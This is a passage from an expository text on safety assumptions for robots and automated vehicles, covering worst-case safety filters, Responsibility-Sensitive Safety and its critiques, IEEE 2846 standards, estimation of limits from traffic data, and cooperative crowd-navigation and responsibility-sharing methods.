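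*Winning a Won Game* (2026) adds a task to the safety problem. A four-legged robot has to jump a gap of 25 centimetres, land and then stay safe. In simulation, it also faces adversarial pushes of up to 30 newtons. A comparison method that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but did nothing to prevent a fall on landing.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against real opponents, which, unlike a shove, have their own position and speed and can do more than try to topple the robot. In their game, two four-legged robots on a small field each try to reach the other's end line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, and a collision counts against the robot that was closing in faster. The filter first learns to protect a robot from an opponent whose only goal is to make it fail.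 The policy for winning the game then learns with the filter in place.

A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. If both players have perfect filters, their best strategies provably have no weakness that another safe strategy could exploit. No learned filter is perfect, and extending the proof to imperfect filters is an open problem.

### Why a cautious filter can still fail

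Wu and colleagues' robots avoided safety violations in 90.0% of simulated games between two robots. When a real robot played a human in a version with separate attacking and defending roles, it was safe in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender. These are good results for a hard game, but a perfect worst-case filter starting in its safe set would have had no violations.

Hu reports a larger gap between two filters in the simulated road crossing where a car meets either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Across 1,000 trials with an adversarial opponent, a learned worst-case filter kept the car safe in 77.7%, and the car finished its task within ten seconds in only 37.6%. A less pessimistic filter, which narrowed its assumptions as it learned about the person, did better on both measures, with the car safe in 94.3% of trials and finishing in 99.8%. In Hu and colleagues' tests,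 though, the cautious car never failed at the same crossing, so the results must depend a good deal on how the filter is trained and which opponent it faces.

The equation guarantees safety only inside the safe set, and the more the others might do, the smaller that set is. Outside it, the worst opponent can force a failure whatever the fallback does, so the fallback learns little about which action would be best against a normal opponent. Hu notes that a learned safe set can also be much smaller than the true one, which would make this problem worse. This may partly explain the poor result at the crossing, although the experiment doesn't separate the causes.

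Timing is another problem, because a filter that switches to its fallback only at the edge of the safe set has no room for error if the critic puts the edge in the wrong place. In Oh and colleagues' walking test, a filter of this kind kept the robot safe in only 38% of trials, compared with 16% without a filter and 100% with the barrier function. It also switched back and forth so abruptly that the robot made little progress. An extra margin can help. In the ISAACS test, the monitor that relied on the critic had no failures once it intervened at a slightly positive value instead of zero. But Hsu and colleagues had to tune that margin by hand, which is difficult before a robot has been deployed.

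Repeated testing can put a number on the remaining risk. Hu starts a simulated car from random states in the learned safe set and counts the failures. If N trials produce none, the failure probability is below ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

For example, 20,000 trials without a failure would show with 99.999% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.06%. But this bound applies only to the simulated opponent. Hu used a strong adversary and expects milder opponents to cause no more failures. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for every opponent.

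### What the worst case buys and what it costs

If the solution is exact, the guarantee holds whatever the others' motives or errors, as long as they stay within the physical limits. The driver in the next lane could be aggressive, asleep or testing the robotaxi for fun. The designer needs to know the limits, such as the top speed of a person or the strongest push a robot will receive, but doesn't need data on how people usually behave. If that behaviour changes, the guarantee still holds, though a statistical one might not.

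This makes the model most useful where the limits are tight. Mitsch and colleagues' proof of passive safety is a worst-case guarantee of this kind. It keeps the safe set usable by not counting a collision as a failure if the robot is stationary when it happens.

Without some concession of that sort, the safe set can be empty, as it is for a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway. Several agents together can also make it empty, even when each alone would be manageable. Suppose the warehouse robot is in a long, narrow aisle and every contact counts as a failure. If a person approaches from the front at 1.5 metres a second, the robot can reverse at 2 metres a second. If the person comes from behind, it can drive forward. If two people approach from opposite ends, no action is safe because each escape route leads to the other person.

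Each additional person also multiplies the number of possibilities. If each person has five possible moves, three people have 125 combinations, and the robot's action has to be safe against all of them, including those that would happen only if the three planned an ambush. A robot that plans this way may not move at all in a crowd, a problem that the cooperative models are meant to solve.

How much useful work the filter prevents depends partly on whether the agent trained with it. Wu and colleagues added the same filter to policies that had learned the game without one. This raised the share of games without a violation by as much as 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Those policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. The policy that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, while none of the others won more than 53.5% with the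 filter added. An agent can learn to work within the restrictions, as long as they leave it enough room to do its task.

A worst-case monitor leaves the purchasing agent almost no freedom to act. A seller's agent can always take the money and deliver nothing, so the monitor has to block every payment due before delivery, even to an honest shop. Physical limits don't rule out much here, because a seller's program can send any text at all.

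## Limiting the assumption to foreseeable behaviour

Human drivers judge what they can reasonably expect from others on the road. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the most developed attempt to turn such judgements into a bounded assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published it in 2017. RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt someone. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable. RSS replaces that judgement with formulas that a car can check while it drives.

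It has five rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The rule about the car in front has the simplest formula. It gives the smallest gap from which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes:

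d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. When the front car brakes, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a. Once it has responded, it brakes at b_r or harder. The bounded assumption is b_f, the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The other values describe the present speeds or the rear car, which is the controlled one.

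Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 6. If it accelerates at the maximum rate throughout the response time, it covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 metres per second. It then needs another 58.5 metres to stop, for a total of 71.4 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it travels at least 39.1 metres before it stops. The safe gap is the difference, about 32 metres.

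If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car could not count on those 39.1 metres and would need a gap of about 71 metres. Each 5-metre car would then take up 76 metres of lane instead of 37. At this speed, a lane could carry at most about 1,180 cars an hour, compared with 2,410 under the weaker assumption. Preparing for an instant stop therefore halves the road's capacity, but it protects the rear car in rare cases, such as when the front car hits a stationary lorry.

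The safe gap also depends on how hard the controlled car brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives sample values with a shorter response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of 2 metres a second squared, but comfortable braking of only 4 metres a second squared. In the example above, these values would raise the gap to about 50 metres. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the formula by replacing the constant rates with *braking profiles*, which describe how each car's speed falls until it stops. A car could then brake gently at first and harder later, as long as the two profiles never lead to a collision.

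### The proper response and the proof

When the gap falls below d_min, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that has stopped must wait for a safe gap before it drives off.

Like the proof of Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem about fallbacks, this one works by induction from one safe moment to the next. If the gap is safe, the cars cannot collide without first getting too close. When the gap reaches the limit, it is by definition still large enough for the proper response to succeed. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car at rest, and a car at rest sets off again only when the gap is safe. Either way, the cars return to a safe moment and the argument repeats.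 It holds for the whole drive, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_f or rolls backwards.

Hasuo describes how RSS can serve as a monitor, with the distance formula as the check and the proper response as the fallback. If no rule covers a situation, the ordinary driving software runs without this protection.

RSS treats sideways movement similarly. The safe lateral distance leaves room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then steer out of the drift, with a small margin between them. Cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind has to brake.

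The controlled car checks every other car separately and obeys the strictest limit that results. Ten neighbours therefore need ten checks, whereas solving a worst-case game requires considering all their combined moves. This works only if the duties never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider what would happen if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. It might then have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front. The basic rules therefore don't require a car to get out of the way of a driver behind it.

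The rule about preventing accidents fills part of this gap. If another driver fails to respond properly, the controlled car predicts that the driver will carry on in the same way, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the crash without breaking its duties to anyone else. The car must carry out such a manoeuvre if one exists.

The assumption about pedestrians depends on where they are. On a residential street, a person standing still may set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the person can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, so the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away. At a crossing where pedestrians have a red light, the car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out anyway, the car must stop if it still can, but under RSS it is not responsible if it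 is too late to stop.

The car must also allow for traffic it can't see, but only for traffic that behaves reasonably. At a blind junction, it may assume an upper limit on the speed of a hidden car. It may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run into the road. Without such limits, cars would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. But children do run out, and many driving instructors would teach learners to assume that one might.

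### What "utopia" leaves out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend their proof of "utopia", in which everyone complies and nobody crashes, from a single lane to roads with several lanes, junctions and hidden traffic. Each car's safety still depends on the other cars, so the guarantees could be circular, as at the doorway. RSS avoids this in a line of cars because b_r, the braking a car must apply for the car in front, is less than b_f, the hardest braking the car behind must allow for. At junctions, priority rules decide which car has to wait.

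Most obviously, the assumption leaves out people who break the rules. Hasuo considers a world without accidents unrealistic for this reason, and sees a more practical use for RSS in deciding who is liable after a crash. The theorem also covers only decisions, and assumes that the sensors are accurate and the brakes work. It doesn't cover events that no road user causes, such as a falling tree or, in Hasuo's example, a comet that hits the car in front and stops it dead.

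Once somebody breaks the rules, it can be unclear even who is to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the rear car could not see. The rear car may be unable to stop in time. To be sure of stopping, it would have had to allow for a hidden vehicle all along, which at 30 metres a second means a gap of about 45 metres even with very strong brakes. Motorway drivers often leave less. Under RSS, the rear car may assume that the front car will respond properly to whatever is ahead, so the rear car is not at fault, and neither is the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether that driver can be blamed.

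### Objections to the rules

The distance formula compares where the two cars come to rest. That is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear car, as the proof assumes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. The rear car may then hit the front car while both are still moving, even though by the formula it should stop well behind. The paper adds a condition on the smallest gap at any time during braking.

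Their other objection is harder to answer. A car's braking depends on the slope, the bend, the tyres and the road surface, and these can change in the middle of an emergency stop. In the worked example, suppose the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared on dry road, but the rear car is on a wet patch where it can brake at only 3. The safe gap rises from 32 metres to 91, so a car that kept to the formula a moment ago is now much too close. Few people would want to use a car that always allowed for ice on a hill.

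Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions into many small sets, each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised its conditions correctly. They prefer this to putting probabilities into the formula, which would weaken the proof, and they warn that choosing a "worst" value that is only usually the worst hides the problem. For example, most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), but better tyres or brakes can raise the front car's limit, and the rear car has no way to know.

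Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) also examine the rules in *Algorithmic Ethics*, using *deontic logic*, the logic of obligations and permissions. They object to checking each of the other cars separately, because this makes a car answerable for its own collisions but not for one between two others. A driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car may run into that one. In their logic, a car counts as bringing about such a crash if it could refrain from doing so and does not. They conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents.

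The formal result applies only if the car's action guarantees the crash, whatever the others do. Unnecessary braking usually only makes a crash more likely, so the proof covers fewer cases than the example suggests. The example is still a fair criticism, because a monitor that checks only its own car's gaps would not detect the problem. To detect it, the monitor would have to check other cars together, and RSS would lose some of the simplicity that makes its checks fast.

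Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find a second flaw in the rule about right of way. It forbids drivers to take the right of way but doesn't require anyone to give it, so four cars could wait at a crossroads forever. They add a duty on the group to let somebody go. Under a careless formal version, a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid entering the junction could meet its obligation only by making everyone else give way, which it has no power to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also leave out the rules on poor visibility and on preventing accidents as too vague to formalise, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supply mathematical definitions for both.

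An earlier version of the analysis, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020), also assumes that all the agents pursue a common goal. This fits the premise that everyone follows RSS, but in mixed traffic a driver in a hurry does not share that goal, and a monitor in another car cannot make the driver adopt it.

Hasuo's concerns are more practical. Each of the many driving situations needs its own rule and its own proof. People have written most of the proofs by hand, without a computer to check them, so mistakes are likely in the complicated cases. But a rule proved correct stays correct, so the collection can grow over time, and a monitor can use the existing rules.

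### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values. A very high b_f would make the assumption almost always true but make driving extremely defensive, and they see no purely technical way to balance safety against usefulness. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also treats this balance as varying between cultures.

A stronger reason for a public decision is that, in RSS, the limit one driver may assume is also a limit the other driver must respect. If b_f is 8, a person who brakes at 9 to avoid a child has broken the rules and may be held responsible when the car behind hits them. A company that chose b_f for its own cars would therefore be setting a duty for everyone who drives in front of those cars.

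Standards leave much of the choice to developers. IEEE 2846, issued by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in April 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated vehicles (IEEE, 2022). It does not require them to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

The standard requires developers to include a bound for each quantity they make assumptions about, but it doesn't set the values. IEEE (2022), an overview of the standard, describes these bounds situation by situation. When a car follows another, its safety model has to include a maximum for the front car's braking. If there is also a car behind, the model has to include that driver's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and longest response time. Other situations include people who cross against a red signal and vehicles hidden by a bus or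 a hill.

Behaviour counts as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition sets no minimum rate. A strict reading would bring back much of the worst-case model, because with enough data even something that happens once in a hundred million miles has a measurable rate. A loose reading would let a developer ignore anything missing from its own records.

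Compliance with IEEE 2846 also doesn't prove that a car is safe. IEEE's working group says the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the final version would follow in the summer.

IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE (2025) describes as a recommended practice, gives guidance on the missing numbers. It explains how to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and test them by checking how the safety model then behaves. For example, a developer might compare the gaps that result from limits of 8 and 10 metres a second squared against targets for safety and traffic flow, which the developer again sets.

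In May 2026, the working group that writes these documents had eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attended as observers. These companies know the subject well, but they gain from limits that let their cars drive faster, while other road users share the risk if the limits are too low. Outsiders would at least need to see the values. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that the published account of Safety Force Field, Nvidia's rival to RSS, does not give the assumptions it uses.

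Some regulators have set numerical limits on the braking a car must allow for. IEEE's overview cites a German rule under which an automated car may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres a second squared. In the worked example, this raises the gap from 32 metres to 40 and lowers the lane's capacity to about 1,990 cars an hour. If a car kept only 32 metres and the front car braked at the limit, the rear car would hit it at nearly 10 metres a second, unless it braked harder than its planned 6 metres a second squared. Braking at 7 would be just enough to avoid the collision, and the RSS rule about preventing accidents would require it if the car could do so safely.

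The overview also cites UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and classifies any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE presents this as a precedent for defining what is foreseeable. But the figure applies to the automated car's own braking, so it limits other road users' behaviour only indirectly.

The regulation's more important contribution is a model of a competent and careful human driver. The model is based on what such a driver could prevent, rather than on what other road users may do, as in RSS. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared, within 0.6 seconds. The automated system should avoid a car that cuts in if this driver could, but the test doesn't cover cut-ins too sudden for the driver to avoid.

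The two approaches can give different answers. In the worked example, if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the model driver would need a gap of about 38 metres. The automated car would need 32, because it responds much sooner, even though it brakes less hard. A human benchmark is easy to explain to the public and doesn't require a list of every way that others might behave. However, it can excuse a machine from a crash that the machine could have avoided but a person could not.

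### Estimating the limits from traffic

IEEE 2846 does not set the numbers, so one option is to measure what road users do. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour. The recordings contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the controlled one, picked out the situations that matched the standard, and recorded the most extreme value of each quantity.

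In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². For cyclists in front, the maximum was 2.46 m/s². This is gentle braking, a quarter to a third of the 8 m/s² in the worked example. If a designer put 2.01 into the RSS formula and left the other values unchanged, the safe gap would be zero, both at 25 metres per second and at the campus speed limit. The corrected formula from Koopman and colleagues gives 1.4 metres. Either gap would be far too short if the driver in front had to brake hard.

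The figures for pedestrians show the opposite problem. Among 1,464 cases of people crossing without a marked crossing, the highest acceleration was 6.45 metres a second squared. That is more than twice the 3.09 that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, so it seems more likely to be a tracking error than a real acceleration. A maximum depends on a single observation, so it can be too low because nothing unusual happened or too high because of one bad measurement.

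Published values vary widely too. IEEE's overview lists top pedestrian speeds from 1.8 metres a second for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 for someone running across a junction. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts traffic movements, estimates the RSS limits from the recorded movements of the road users around it and distinguishes motorways from city streets. This makes the limits less conservative, but a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard when a child appears.

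The Aachen study cannot show how often real drivers exceed its limits, because the limits are the highest values in its own data. As a rough estimate, if further cases resembled the first 328 and were independent of them, the next one would have a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding a given limit. Over another 328 cases, or about three more hours of video at the same site, the chance would be one half, which makes the limit a weak basis for a guarantee.

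The same data leave much uncertainty about higher limits. None of the 328 vehicles braked harder than 8 metres per second squared, but under the previous section's formula for failure-free trials, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 110 would do so. A car in city traffic could meet that many vehicles in a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million cases without an exception. At the pace of the Aachen recordings, that would take around three years of continuous filming and would still cover only one campus. Companies with large fleets of automated cars could collect the cases far sooner, since the cars' sensors already measure how the vehicles ahead brake.

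## Counting on others to help avoid harm

A bounded assumption rules out the worst behaviour by others, but it seldom includes them making room, which a robot in a crowd may need. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the *freezing robot problem*, in which the surroundings become so complicated that the robot's planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. People get through the same crowd by moving aside for each other, and a cooperative model lets the robot count on some of that help.

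### Why better prediction is not enough

When a planner predicts each person's movements separately, its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. The area where each person might be grows until these areas together cover the whole floor. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), proves that more accurate predictions solve this problem only while the crowd is sparse.

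The proof assumes that the planner has perfect predictions of the paths n people will take. The planner scores each possible path for the robot by its length, plus a penalty for collisions, and looks for the lowest score. Because the people's paths are fixed, the robot can use only the floor they leave free. Adding people to the same floor leaves less free space, so the lowest available score rises, and in a dense enough crowd no clear path remains. Real predictions are uncertain, so each person's possible positions cover even more of the floor.

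The problem arises because the people's paths are predicted first and the robot's path is planned around them, so the plan cannot account for people moving aside. Suppose two people walk side by side towards the warehouse robot and fill the aisle. Even a perfect prediction of where they would walk without the robot leaves no gap for it, though they would probably move apart to let it through.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

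One option is to predict how people would react to each path the robot might take. Trautman rejects a version in which everyone gives way, because the planner could then pick any path it liked, and the robot would be a danger to anyone who didn't move. In *joint prediction*, the robot is just one more member of the crowd, and the planner works out everybody's paths at the same time:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) ⋯ p(f_n | z)

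Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, and z is everything the sensors have observed so far. Each factor p(f_i | z) is the probability of one path when the planner considers that person alone. Z scales the total to 1. The new part is ψ, which makes a combination of paths less likely if any two members of the crowd come close to each other. For every pair and every moment, it contains the factor

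1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is about how close people come when they pass each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both are in the same place, 0.4 at distance h and 0.99 at three times that distance.

In the aisle, the most likely path for each of the two people and for the robot is straight ahead, but ψ makes it almost impossible for all three to take that path. If the people each step aside a little and the robot goes between them, their individual paths are slightly less likely, but the combination is far more likely. The software finds this combination by sampling many paths for the people and the robot, weighting each combination by ψ and picking the best. The robot takes only the first step of its path, then the software repeats the calculation with new observations.

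This repetition also helps when somebody doesn't make room. At first the planner predicts that the person will move over. If the person keeps coming straight on, the observations gradually outweigh that prediction, and the robot goes round them if it still has the time and space.

Trautman first tested the method on ten scenes from overhead video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. The planner had to get between the same two points as a real pedestrian. Its paths were on average 2% shorter than the pedestrian's. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately took paths 6% longer than the pedestrian's and usually went around the crowd. But people in a video cannot react to a simulated robot. The real pedestrian had opened the gaps that the planner used, so the test did not show whether people would make the same room for a machine.

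### A robot in the lunch crowd

Trautman ran a real robot through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology 488 times over about three months. It had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres a second. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. The joint planner updated its plan about ten times a second, considering only the five people the robot was most likely to hit. Signs at the doors warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it.

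Trautman followed a few metres behind the robot with an emergency stop. The rule was to use it if the robot came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. Any such run counted as unsafe.

The planner that predicted people separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. With joint prediction, the planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. A version that also estimated where each person was heading, such as to the pizza counter, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. The planner that predicted people separately had those estimates too, so modelling cooperation helped more than predicting individuals well.

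Both planners failed more often in denser crowds. The separate planner failed in more than half its runs at 0.3 people per square metre, and in more than 80% at 0.55. The best joint planner stayed below 30% up to 0.65, but failed in all five of its runs above 0.8, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder. Its speed was comparable to that of people who drove the robot by remote control, but it failed more often, as none of the 85 runs with human drivers needed an emergency stop. Trautman nevertheless describes its performance as comparable to theirs.

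The difference between the planners is too large to be chance, though the room probably increased it. The separate planner often tried to avoid people by creeping along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. In an open hall, that planner might only have been slow. Trautman had also designed the joint planner and decided when to press the stop, so the evidence would have been stronger if the person judging when to stop hadn't known which planner was running.

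A simpler planner, which looked only half a second ahead, froze in crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre, mostly waiting for them to thin out. But overcaution sets in well before a planner stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites a threefold drop in performance as density rises from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. It counts an automated car that creeps across a junction without ever stopping as a case of the same problem.

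They blame a wrong estimate of people's willingness to give up space, which can change during an encounter. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian reach a doorway from opposite sides, and it is wide enough for both. A planner that predicts the pedestrian separately makes the robot dodge. A joint planner that uses the pedestrian's behaviour in open space predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then rush through, and plans an equally aggressive move for the robot. When the joint planner lets both sides become more accommodating near the door, they pass smoothly. This is a single simulated encounter, so it doesn't show how often the problem matters, but it does show that joint prediction can make a robot too bold as well as too timid.

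In moderate crowds, a robot can avoid much of the freezing without anyone's help. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict which pedestrians are about to converge in front of the robot, and steer it round that area with the smallest possible turn. In difficult scenes, this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. They accept that beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid entirely unless people cooperate. In an aisle, the robot may have no way round people, however few there are.

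Frozone works with a policy that learned collision avoidance by trial and error. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) also uses a learned policy, which coordinates with people without an explicit model of how they cooperate. The designer does not have to write such a model, but a monitor has no stated assumption about people's cooperation to check.

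### Splitting the work in half

Joint prediction estimates how much room others will make. If all the agents are robots, their designers can set the amount with a rule. In *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), each robot in a pair works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would avoid a collision. It makes half of that change and relies on the other robot to make the other half.

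Suppose two robots, each half a metre wide, approach head-on from 4 metres apart, each moving at 2 metres a second. They will meet in one second, and to pass, their centres must be half a metre apart sideways by then. Each robot therefore moves sideways at 0.25 metres a second, in opposite directions. If only one does so, they are 0.25 metres short and collide.

In practice, the robot recalculates many times a second. If the other robot has not made its half of the change, that half is still missing at the next step, and the robot makes half of it. In this idealised case, ten updates a second would let the robot pass with almost the full clearance, because it has room to do the other robot's share too.

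Trautman tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, the forerunner of ORCA, in the dining hall. The method provably prevents collisions when all the robots follow it, but it was unsafe there even with a single pedestrian, and sometimes the robot seemed not to respond to a person walking straight at it. This was partly because tracking was noisy and partly because the method wrongly assumes that people choose their velocities by the same rule as the robot.

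Control barrier functions can divide the work in a similar way. The robust version makes the controlled agent alone keep the function h from falling too quickly towards zero. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, divide the duty among all N agents. If R is the total effort required at this moment, agent i's own contribution c_i must satisfy

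c_i ≥ R/N + γ_i

The adjustment γ_i is zero for an even share, positive for a larger share and negative for a smaller one. If the adjustments sum to zero or more and every agent meets its own condition, adding the conditions together shows that the contributions total at least R, and h never becomes negative.

Suppose the warehouse robot meets the second firm's robot head-on in an aisle, with 2 metres between them. Each travels at 2 metres a second, so they approach each other at 4. To stop in time, their braking must add up to 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres per second squared. An even split makes each responsible for 2, the most the warehouse robot can manage. If both brake at that rate, each travels one metre and they stop just as they meet.

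If the second robot doesn't brake, the combined braking falls short by 2 metres per second squared. Even if the warehouse robot brakes by its full original share, the robots collide after about 0.6 seconds at a closing speed of 2.8 metres a second, down from 4. Recalculating doesn't help this time, because after a quarter of a second the required combined braking has risen to 5.8 metres per second squared, and the warehouse robot's half, 2.9, is more than its brakes can deliver.

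### Learning the shares from drivers

People rarely split the work of avoiding harm evenly. A driver usually has to do more to avoid the car in front than the car behind. Cosner and colleagues train a neural network to estimate these shares from recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district. When a car slows down, the recording doesn't show whether the driver had to slow for safety or wanted to, so their method attributes as much of the driver's behaviour to responsibility as the data allow.

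The resulting shares of responsibility match common sense. The car behind gets a larger share than the car in front, and a car waiting at a junction gets a larger share than one already crossing.

The researchers then used the shares in a safety filter and tested it in 120 simulated scenes of ten seconds each. They made the driving software accelerate more than it should, to give the filter something to correct. For comparison, they also tested a worst-case filter and an even split:

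| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a safety violation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance covered (index) | 290 | 309 | 308 |
| Human driving that breaks the filter's condition | 44% | 8% | 10% |

The worst-case filter covered about 6% less distance than the one with learned shares and spent almost three times as long off the road. It would also have rejected 44% of the recorded human driving, which suggests how much people rely on each other. The difference in safety violations, one against three, is too small to rank the filters. The scenes come from ordinary traffic, where most drivers help avoid harm, so the test doesn't show how the filter performs when a driver does nothing to help.

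A learned share describes what drivers in one district usually do but, unlike a limit in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, does not oblige them to do it. A single number can also be a poor description. Suppose that when two lanes merge, the other driver does all the braking half the time and none the rest of the time. If the merge requires 4 metres per second squared of braking in total, the other driver contributes 2 on average, but always either 4 or 0 in a given encounter. A filter that counts on the average brakes needlessly in half of the encounters and brakes 2 metres per second squared too little in the others.

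Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore train a model on INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded driving, to give a probability for each possible division of the work. In the merging example, such a model could give a 50% chance that the other driver will not help at all. A designer can then decide how small that chance must be before the monitor may count on the other driver, although this only bounds the probability of harm.

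### Robots with assigned duties

An operator that controls a whole fleet can assign each robot's share of responsibility for avoiding collisions instead of guessing it. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that robots with separate safety filters often duplicate each other's work, which makes the group overcautious. Their coordination software divides the collision-avoidance duties among the robots, and each robot enforces only its own. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to distribute the duties, and the robots kept a safe distance in simulations with groups of different sizes.

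The duplication that these methods remove also protects the robots when one fails. Ten robots form 45 pairs. If every robot must avoid every other, there are 90 duties, and a pair keeps some protection when one member fails. Assigning each pair's duty to only one robot reduces the total to 45, or four or five per robot if divided evenly. If one robot then fails to do its part, four or five pairs have no protection, because the filters of the other robots in those pairs no longer account for it.

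The auction paper is about cooperating robots, so its simulations do not measure this loss. Melcer and colleagues' tests of shields do not measure it either. A useful trial would replace one robot in ten, then two in ten, with robots that ignore their duties, and count the collisions. Until someone runs that trial, two firms that share a warehouse have little basis for adopting assigned duties, because neither can make the other's robots comply.

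### A fallback that needs no help

Cooperative models, which assume that people will help avoid collisions, get robots moving again, but their guarantees hold only if people do help. A driver who is looking at a phone may not do the half of the braking that the model assumes. People may also notice that a robot always yields and stop making room for it. A worst-case guarantee avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on anyone's help, but it may make the robot too cautious to reach its destination.

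The natural response is to plan on cooperation but keep a fallback that works without it. In the aisle, the warehouse robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and the second robot covers 2 metres in that time. If the warehouse robot starts braking while they are still 3 metres apart, it will be at rest before any contact. It can therefore keep its speed until that point and brake only if the other robot hasn't slowed down. If it could rely on the other robot completely, it could wait until they were 2 metres apart, so the fallback needs one extra metre of clearance, plus some allowance for reaction time. This provides only passive safety, because the second robot can still run into the warehouse robot after it has stopped.

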